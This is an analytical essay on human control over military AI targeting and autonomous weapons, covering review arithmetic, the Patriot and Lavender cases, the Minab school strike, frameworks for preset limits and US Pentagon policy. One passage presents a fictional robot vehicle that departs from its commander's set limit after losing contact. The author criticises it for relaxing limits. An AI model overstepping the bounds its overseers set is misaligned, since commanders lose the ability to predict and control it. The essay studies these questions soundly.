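A simple calculation shows how much the quality of review matters. Suppose software flags 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The number of wrong targets that people go on to approve is

wrong targets approved = targets flagged × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught).

Out of 100 errors, hasty reviewers who catch 20% leave 80, while careful reviewers who catch 80% leave 20. The last column of the table shows the careful reviewers' results if 60 of the errors come from an outdated record that they also rely on. They catch none of those 60 and 80% of the other 40, which leaves 68 errors.

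| | Hasty review | Careful review | Careful review with a shared bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets flagged | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 80 | 32 |
| Wrong targets approved | 80 | 20 | 68 |

A human is in the loop in every column. The reviewers in the last column are as conscientious as those in the middle column, but they do little better than the hasty group because they lack independent information.

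Careful review takes much longer. One person spending 20 seconds on each target can get through the list in about five and a half hours, but at 15 minutes each, the work takes 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. Careful reviewers may also reject sound targets. If they wrongly reject 5% of the 900 correct ones, the force passes up 45 legitimate targets, some of which may later kill its own soldiers.

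An increase in the number of targets flagged can cancel out the benefit of more careful review. If faster software flags 5,000 targets with the same error rate, 500 are wrong, and careful reviewers miss 100 of them. That is more than the hasty reviewers missed when the list was shorter. A commander could truthfully report that review had improved even though mistaken attacks had increased.

These catch rates are hypothetical, but an armed force could measure its own by inserting targets it knows are wrong into the queue and counting how many its reviewers reject. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

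### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the jet seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

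The British inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Their battery lacked the communications that might have given them a wider picture of the sky. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The crew had the authority to hold fire but lacked a good reason to use it, because almost everything in front of them pointed to a missile.

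A day later, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned that a radar had locked on to his aircraft fired a missile at the source, which was a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the last case in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, which gave people time to check a track before anything could fire. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode and still classified the track as a threat, so it launched. The officer had authority and some time, but did not foresee that the order would cause a launch.

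In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that real targets were rare. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a computer misclassified one friendly flight in a thousand, it would produce 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile. A crew that had trained mainly on attacks would expect most alarms to be real.

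### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of human approval without a real decision concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

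According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women. Officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind a score. The army also allegedly accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

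If this is accurate, the review could catch hardly any of the errors that mattered. Reviewers would notice a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but they would always approve a male teacher or a man who had inherited a militant's phone as a target. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake, because Israel did not attack everyone on the list.

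The Israel Defense Forces have denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said their analysts must independently verify that each target meets the relevant legal and military criteria.

Part of this dispute is about words, because a system that combines many sources into a score could be called a database. The disagreement over review is more substantial, because an analyst who confirms only a target's sex has not independently verified the target. Several officers gave Abraham consistent accounts, which makes the allegation hard to dismiss, but they were anonymous and may have described the practice of only some units. The army has not published records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected, though such records would largely settle the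 matter.

### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

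Many people suspected that AI had chosen the school, because US forces were using it heavily at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible, and that officials thought the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. It also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with the Maven targeting system to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the probable cause was an intelligence error.

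The error seems to have been an old one. Military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had at some point recorded that it was a school, but the strike went ahead, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said that military databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since the commanders overrode warnings from their own databases.

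An October Bloomberg report, summarised by EconoTimes, gives AI a larger part. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the school for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had been reduced, did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

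The two accounts can both be true, since some people may have ignored the warnings while others trusted the recommendations. Together they suggest that Maven passed on a mistake that was already in the records. A staff working by hand from the same records could have made the same mistake. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recalls American strikes in Afghanistan that hit a medical facility in 2015 and, in 2021, civilians who had been misidentified. The public evidence doesn't show whether AI made the error less likely to be caught, though somebody with hours to spend on the list might have found the analyst's note or looked at a map.

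At Minab, the record attached to the building was wrong, so the error did not require the software to misrecognise anything. An often-quoted figure on Maven's accuracy therefore has little bearing on the case, since it measures how well an earlier version recognised things in images. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather.

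The UN mission focused on how US forces had verified the target. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (AP, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*), though press accounts differ on which crime it named. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the building without properly checking what it was, and did not think the missiles had missed a nearby military target. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as saying that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly.

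The Pentagon's inquiry has moved slowly. Cohen reports that an outside general had submitted findings by April, but that by July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One official said the inquiry replaced that review, and that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Other sources said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers still planning strikes. IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported a plan to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. In late October the findings were still unpublished, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not show how much the person knew.

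The military has meanwhile given AI more of the checking. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also draw on more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes could provide the independent information that was missing at Minab, although Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself. They could also encourage omission errors if busy reviewers start treating the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound.

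### Is a late human check worth having?

Human review can catch errors because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. If one in ten targets flagged by a program is wrong, and a reviewer with separate information catches four in five of those errors, the reviewer wrongly approves only one flagged target in fifty. People can also respond to things that no designer thought of, such as a row of children's bicycles outside a supposed barracks. A reviewer who has to sign for a target also has a reason to ask where the information came from, which may improve the work of those who prepare it.

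Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that this last-minute check is the least reliable safeguard in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one that may be harmless or full of explosives. Defenders of human judgment say that a soldier can read the context, such as how the van moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro replies that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue make unreliable at that moment.

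Santoro thinks that if battles are too unusual for any model, they are too unusual for people as well, because a situation that defeats a system trained on extensive data is unlikely to be clear to one frightened person with a few seconds to act. He adds that any decision about the van trades the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing civilians. He argues that political and military leaders should set that balance beforehand so that it doesn't vary between operators. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing single decisions.

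Davidovic reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She argues that whether a system is safer with a human in the loop is a factual question, and that if tests show it works better without one, safety is no reason to keep one. She also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and defining several in advance, if the evidence is equally good.

Santoro's argument is persuasive for the case he describes, in which a person has seconds to decide and no more information than the machine, but it is weaker in other cases. A unit's model may lack a cue that engineers could build into it, while a soldier may have heard on the radio that a family is fleeing in a white van. Even a person who is no better than the machine at classifying the van can stop it at a distance, ask for another look or let it pass. Designers can give a system similar options, but to use them it must detect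 when its classification is unreliable, which is difficult in the novel situations at issue.

Many targets are less urgent. The school at Minab was a fixed building already on planners' list before the war began, and somebody could have checked it without slowing soldiers under fire. Minab also counts against relying on earlier decisions alone, because the old record and the rushed planning both came before the final approval. A late check might have saved the school if it had used fresh information, but checking only the old record would probably have let the strike go ahead.

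The task Santoro gives operators is also difficult. To notice that a system is drifting, they need to know which of its past targets were wrong, and at Minab this was still not fully known months later. A pattern may also take many strikes to emerge, whereas one wrong record can lead to a strike that kills a school full of children on the first day without changing the averages. Operators who watch a system that nearly always works are also prone to automation bias, much as Skitka's students were. Kahn is more hopeful about armed forces, because they control their users' training, testing and procedures more closely than most companies can.

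## Setting a system's limits in advance

If a check in the last few seconds often comes too late to help, people could keep control by deciding beforehand what a weapon may do. A commander might let a group of drones find and attack tanks without anyone approving each attack, but only in one valley and only until four o'clock. People have then set the framework, meaning the goals, target types, area and time limits within which the drones act.

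*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph written for the US Army War College, takes this idea furthest. It argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them. An essay from the Hoover Institution makes the milder claim that people have the most control over a weapon during the early political and design decisions, and the least while it is in use.

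Deveraux also wants the Pentagon to define "the loop" as everything that goes into designing and using a weapon, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. Under that definition, a drone launched on a guess would count as much under control as one whose mission a staff had planned for a week. It is more useful to ask which limits people set, how tight they are, and whether they still make sense when the weapon fires.

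### What people can fix beforehand

An autonomous weapon attacks when it detects something that matches a target description set by people, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or where or when. Each limit on the weapon reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tracked armoured vehicles | Who is inside them |
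| Area | A box on the map, minus a village | Who enters the box after launch |
| Duration | Two hours | What changes during the two hours |
| Number and size of attacks | Twelve small warheads, at most two per vehicle | Whether any particular attack is right |
| Conditions for aborting | Return to base if the camera fails | Problems that the sensors cannot detect |
| Authority to change the limits | Only the brigade commander may extend the time | What to do if nobody can reach the weapon |

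Deveraux suggests a checklist that staffs must complete before a launch. It would include several of these limits, such as flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. The authority to launch would depend on the risk. A division or joint task force might control weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.

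*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) proposes a wider scheme that covers limits on the weapon, control of its environment, and interaction between people and the machine. The report was a joint project of the International Committee of the Red Cross and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

Most of the limits in the table apply to the weapon. To limit the target type, engineers have to write a profile, a set of measurable features such as heat, weight, speed, radio emissions or shape in an image. This works better for tanks, which only armed forces normally own, than for pick-up trucks. But even a good profile only describes what an object is like, and legal protection also depends on how people are using it. Since people and objects can gain or lose that protection within minutes, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a profile alone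 can't prevent unlawful attacks.

Controlling the environment means keeping people who should not be hit away from the weapon. A navy can declare a zone closed to civilian ships, and air defenders can warn off airliners by radio. On land, armies have fenced minefields and put up warning signs, but these did too little to protect civilians, and in 1997 a treaty banned anti-personnel mines. The method suits places where a force already controls who comes and goes, which it rarely does in territory the enemy holds.

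Interaction during the attack includes supervision, a veto and remote control. It can take a surprising number of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

Twelve drones, each carrying one payload (a piece of equipment such as a camera or a weapon), would need 12 people for the drones, 12 for the payloads and one safety officer, or 25 in all. A force that buys autonomous drones to save on operators is unlikely to provide that many.

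If the enemy jams the radio link, extra supervisors won't help, so the limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to be tighter. Boulanin and colleagues think that some weapons aimed at objects could do without supervision in narrow circumstances. Weapons aimed at people are likely to need closer human involvement in all circumstances, because a soldier may surrender at any moment. They also think that decisions made during design and planning cannot replace a judgment about the particular attack. Deveraux disagrees and would count proper planning by a trained and certified staff as enough human judgment to launch.

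American experience suggests that the size of the search area and the length of the search matter a great deal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army fired an artillery shell called Sense and Destroy Armor. Each shell released two small munitions on parachutes, which scanned a circle roughly 150 metres across as they fell and fired down at any armoured vehicle they detected. Deveraux reports that they destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. The Air Force and Army had also been developing the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which could fly around searching a much wider area. Its tests were successful, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary whom Deveraux quotes, leaders feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially as the search area or the mission grew.

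### Four ways to write the framework

The crew of an Aegis warship can load rules and let the system fire on any track that fits them. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, proposes extending this practice to drones. The commander first picks a program, which sets the classes of target, the rules for attacking them and the degree of autonomy. Carey thinks that programs alone suit a slow warship with a large crew better than a drone. In a single flight, a drone may pass over an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, and jamming may stop anyone from switching its program mid-flight.

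The commander divides the map into cells and gives each one a risk class, a limit on autonomy and a time window. Testers rate how reliably each type of drone carries out each program. The drone has the map and a clock on board, so it can change its behaviour without a message from its base when it enters a new cell. When a cell's time window ends, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads new instructions. A drone without satellite navigation gradually loses track of its position, so Carey would bar it from autonomous attacks in any cell where its likely position error is too large.

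After a mistaken attack, investigators could ask who classified the cell, on what evidence, and whether the drone's rating was justified. That is better than asking why an operator clicked "approve" after three seconds. But the map only shows where civilians were when somebody last checked, and Carey admits that keeping it right is "the real work". A 10 by 10 km area contains 100 cells of one square kilometre. An officer who spends two minutes on each needs three hours and 20 minutes, so checking every cell at least once an hour would take at least four officers. Larger cells would make the map quicker to review, but each would be more likely to contain both a tank and a farmhouse.

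*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adapts the advance care directive from medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. Its "advance control directive" would do the same for a commander who will be out of contact with a weapon, or unable to think as fast as it acts. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience to run the mission in simulation. They slow down the fast events and speed up the long quiet ones so that everyone can think them through at a human pace.

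The group then writes down what it has decided. Devitt lists nine items:

- the system's capabilities
- the conditions it needs
- the missions it may carry out
- its legal obligations
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what
- safety procedures
- the recovery of damaged equipment
- the records it must keep

In the field, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and takes the actions authorised for those that match. When communications return, it sends its records to the commander, who can use them to improve the next directive.

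Informed consent is a useful part of the analogy. A patient's directive carries less weight if doctors gave misleading information, and Devitt argues that a commander's signature means little if the commander lacked the relevant facts. But Devitt concedes a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and the conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine won't change its mind. Both points are true, but they don't help much when circumstances change.

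In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating the machine more like a junior officer. Their model is mission command, in which subordinates work out for themselves how to carry out the commander's intent. In their fictional example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander describes the task aloud, and the vehicle offers three routes: one fast and exposed, one partly hidden, and one slow and well hidden. The commander chooses the partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

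A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as what one would expect of a good human subordinate, which is probably true for a rescue. But on the same principle, an armed drone that lost contact could keep searching for tanks after its deadline because its commander wanted them destroyed. Losing the link relaxes the vehicle's limits, whereas in Carey's scheme a drone becomes more restricted the longer it goes without new instructions.

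Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, want to put the commander's intent into the software. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that asking a person to approve the final strike is too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving little to decide. Engineers would instead translate intent and rules of engagement into constraints and numerical weights that shape every automated decision leading up to a strike.

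Their mathematics treats a system's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components, somewhat like the low and high notes in music. Slow components include the purpose of the mission and the policies it must respect, while fast ones are reactions to things like a new sighting. If A(f) is the system's own activity at frequency f, and W(f) is the weight that people assign to it, then the simplest reading of the model is

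S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

where S(f) is what the system actually does. Near a town, for instance, a commander could leave the slow components at full strength (W = 1) and cut the fast ones to a fifth (W = 0.2). The system would keep its mission but respond less to sudden changes.

That may be a good way to make a machine steadier, but many rules of war are prohibitions. An officer who bans attacks on hospitals wants none at all, so cutting them to a fifth would not be enough. The model's constraints could presumably handle this, but the article doesn't explain how staff would turn an order such as "delay the enemy but spare the bridge" into numbers, or check that the numbers match the order. Annett and Giordano's (2026) earlier account of the model, in *Losing the Loop*, keeps compulsory human checkpoints for decisions that could escalate a conflict, so encoding intent need not mean giving up late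 checks altogether.

Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* also proposes weights chosen by commanders, an idea that Carey credits to David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The weights would be explicit and logged, so others could challenge them, but choosing the numbers is difficult. If a program scores a destroyed tank at 30 points and a civilian death at minus 10, it will accept two civilian deaths to destroy one tank. One argument for writing the weights down is that a commander may balk at seeing such a trade-off.

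### Different control for different weapons

Most of these methods are meant to cover many kinds of weapon. A differentiated model instead asks how much human control each weapon needs in each use. It has five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks the target while a person can stop it.
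5. Software selects and attacks targets within the limits of the mission, with no further human involvement.

Boulanin and colleagues use a similar scale, built on work by Daniele Amoroso and others. They warn that if the human's role at levels 2 and 3 is only a rubber stamp, the weapon is in effect autonomous.

The differentiated model requires level 1 or 2 for every weapon unless states have agreed on an exception. Exceptions are if-then rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. If a system only shoots down incoming missiles and the surroundings are orderly, supervision at level 4 may be enough. Approval at level 3 may be enough for targets that people chose during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is a reason to require more control. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the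 weapon operates in such a small area and for such a short time that each attack can be reliably traced to a person's decision.

The history of the Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, gives this some support. The original version could search a designated area and pick its own targets there. That did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a laser-guided mode in which a person selects the target. At least one experienced force therefore decided that limiting the search area was not enough when civilians were present. The model's weakness is its default, because a new weapon may have to wait years for states to agree on an exception, and an enemy who doesn't accept the model could use such a weapon in the meantime.

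### Twelve drones in a box

Suppose a brigade expects an armoured counterattack from an enemy-held area of 10 by 10 km. It sends twelve drones there for two hours to attack armoured vehicles, using the limits in the table above. The staff also forbid attacks within 500 metres of a village clinic. They expect jamming, so they can't rely on supervising the drones.

The box covers 100 square kilometres, more than 5,600 times the area of the circle that each Sense and Destroy Armor munition scanned. A lorry travelling at 30 km/h can cross it in 20 minutes. The lorry could start 60 km outside the box and still arrive before the drones leave, so the planners would need to know about traffic far beyond the box to rule out surprises. Cutting the mission to 20 minutes would reduce that distance to 10 km.

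The planners foresaw that a tank might shelter beside the clinic. When one does, a drone's camera matches it to the target profile, but the drone's map shows that the tank is inside the forbidden circle, so the drone records the sighting and searches elsewhere. Half an hour later the tank drives off, and another drone destroys it two kilometres down the road. No one intervened, yet the drones did what people had chosen, including leaving a dangerous tank alone while it was near patients.

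Now suppose that villagers capture two armoured carriers from retreating soldiers and flee in them, with children and bedding on the roofs. The carriers are tracked, armoured and inside the box, the two hours aren't up, and the clinic is miles away, so the drones attack them. The software has recognised the vehicles correctly and stayed within every limit.

A supervisor with a working video link might have stopped the attack. The planners could also have forbidden attacks on vehicles with people on the outside, but infantry often ride on armoured vehicles, and the enemy would soon learn to protect a tank by putting one soldier on the roof. Under a broader rule, the drones would hold fire whenever they detected something markedly different from what the planners expected, such as a mixed crowd riding away from the front. That could save the refugees if the sensors can detect the difference,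 though some retreating troops would escape too.

The proposals lead to different results if the link is down:

| Proposal | What probably happens to the refugees |
|---|---|
| Preset program and map | The drones attack if the cell's time window is still open |
| Advance control directive | The drones attack unless the planners included a rule for unexpected traffic |
| Meaningful human command | It depends on how the software interprets the purpose of the mission |
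| Synthesized command and control | It depends on the weights and constraints, and on whether the sensors detect civilians |
| Differentiated model | The drones do not attack, because a person has to choose each target |

The differentiated model protects the refugees, but under heavy jamming it also protects every tank in the box. If those tanks then overrun the brigade, its soldiers suffer for that caution. A shorter mission over a smaller area might be better than either forbidding the drones or sending them out for two hours.

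### Do people still set the framework?

An order can list every limit and still leave people with little influence over what happens. Four questions help to test this:

- Who chose the goal?
- Who drew up the options?
- Can the limits be changed during the mission?
- Does anyone understand what the limits permit?

In the drone example, the brigade commander's goal was to stop a counterattack, but the drones' software was set to destroy armoured vehicles. While the enemy is attacking, destroying the vehicles largely serves the commander's goal. If the enemy calls off the attack and retreats, that goal has been met, but the drones go on destroying vehicles until their time runs out.

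Nobody could change the limits once jamming had cut the link, so the commander depended on the deadline set before launch. This makes the deadline perhaps the most important limit. When the link works, it would be sensible to let any supervisor shrink the area or shorten the mission, but to let only the commander extend either.

The staff did not fully understand what they had permitted. They probably thought of their order as "attack enemy tanks", but it allowed attacks on any tracked armoured vehicle, whoever was driving it. An armed force could test for this kind of misunderstanding before launch by having staff describe ten unusual situations, predict what the drones would do in each, and then run the situations in a simulator of the kind Devitt recommends. If they got three of the ten predictions wrong, they would not yet know what they were authorising.

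It is harder to find out where the options came from, because the signed order doesn't show it. Suppose the brigade used target-generating software to choose the box. The software compared 40 areas and displayed the three with the most armoured vehicles. The commander picked one of the three and set all the limits, but the software had already ruled out 37 areas, perhaps including one with fewer tanks and no road that refugees might use. The display also didn't include the options of waiting until dark, mining the road or leaving the enemy alone.

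Annett and Giordano write that early decision-support systems for surveillance have already narrowed the options people perceive before any human review begins, though they don't name a system. The same thing happens in the story of the wounded soldier, where the vehicle drafts all three routes. But the commander can change the settings and see how the risks shift, which gives the commander more influence than picking from a fixed list would.

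Software can shape the limits as well as the targets. It might recommend how long the drones should search, what confidence threshold they must meet before attacking, and which cells on the map are free of civilians. Carey would welcome software that drafts the risk map once it does so better than people, provided that people still make the decisions at a scale they can properly review. But if the same records are used for both the map and the target list, an outdated entry like the one at Minab could make both wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

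Human staffs also narrow the options, and a commander never sees every plan they discard. But the commander can ask an officer why a plan was discarded, and another officer may speak up for it. Something similar is possible with software if designers make it show which options it left out and why. Staff could also write one option of their own before looking at the screen, which should reduce automation bias. This takes time, and a headquarters that bought the software to save time will be tempted to skip it.

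### The objection that nobody can foresee a war

Every proposal that fixes rules early faces the old military objection that planners can't foresee everything that happens in war. Devitt quotes the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that no model of war could support a commander at every moment, and the field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. In 1982, during the Falklands War, a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led to disaster for the British at Goose Green. Planners who can't foresee the course of one battle are unlikely to foresee everything that twelve drones may encounter.

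The usual reply is that orders to soldiers have the same defect. Officers write rules of engagement before they know what their troops will encounter, and an artillery shell can hit people who arrived after the gunners fired. In 2018 the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons compared one confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same complex. The comparison is fair when the area is small, the time is short and everything inside is a lawful target. It is much weaker for a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres, because a shell does not search for targets.

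Soldiers, unlike preset limits, can also make up for bad orders. An infantryman who sees children on a captured carrier can hold his fire even if no rule mentions captured carriers. Designers could give a machine similar freedom to depart from its instructions, as Hepworth and colleagues do, but then the commander can no longer predict from its limits what it will do.

A possible compromise is to let the machine do less than its limits allow, but never more. A drone that was unsure about a carrier would break off, but it could not leave the box or outstay its deadline, however it interpreted the commander's wishes. This suits weapons that hunt for targets, because breaking off is usually safe, although it only helps if the drone can tell that something is wrong. It works badly for the vehicle with the wounded soldier, since stopping at the fallen tree might kill him, and for a ship's defences,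 where holding fire can lead to the crew's deaths.

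## Who writes the limits on military AI

Defence officials decide whether an army can own drones that search for targets, under rules that a minister, a president or a legislature can change. A brigade's staff can then decide where its drones search and for how long. The companies that supply the software may add their own conditions, and governments are negotiating international rules in Geneva.

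### The Pentagon's review

In the United States, the main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy, not law. Its standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", gives a lot of discretion to the officials who apply it. A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of war and even functions of the same weapon.

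The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. A weapon that can't stay within those bounds must break off the attack or request input from an operator. The officials also check for test plans and a preliminary legal review.

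A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The officials now want evidence instead of plans, including realistic tests against an enemy who fights back, trained operators, clear procedures for switching functions off, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't behave as intended.

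An approval covers only the weapon and the use that the officials reviewed. Suppose they approve a drone for attacking tanks in open desert, and the Army later wants to use it against pick-up trucks in towns. The targets and surroundings would be substantially different, so the drone would have to go through both reviews again.

Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
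- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two exemptions for supervised weapons apply only if the weapon fires at objects, so they cover a ship's gun that shoots down missiles but not a sentry gun that targets people. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and must allow for human judgment.

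The armed services are responsible for submitting weapons that need the senior review, and a working group advises them if they ask. Relying on the services to do this is a weak point, because a service in a hurry has a reason to describe its new drone as semi-autonomous to avoid the review.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the basic requirements for human judgment and testing. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

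It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through it. The prospect of review may have discouraged developers, or they may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Congress now requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, so members of the defence committees should know more than the public.

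The directive does not ban any weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update at the Pentagon, said so when the department released it (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon had taken more than ten years to replace the first version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* links the new schedule to the speed of AI development.

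Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was more worried about haste. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked Hegseth what the Pentagon was doing to keep a rewrite on a "compressed" timeline from harming Americans and allies. Both have a point, because yearly reviews would let officials correct a bad rule sooner but would also make it easier to loosen a good one. A weapon that takes five years to develop could also face several versions of the rules.

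The 90 days ended on 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 directive appears to remain the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. If so, a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days and explain the changes.

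The memorandum gives some idea of what the White House wants. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to supervising a system than to approving each target, and the corrective action could come after a mistaken strike. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI but does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so it neither protects the requirement for that judgment nor orders its removal.

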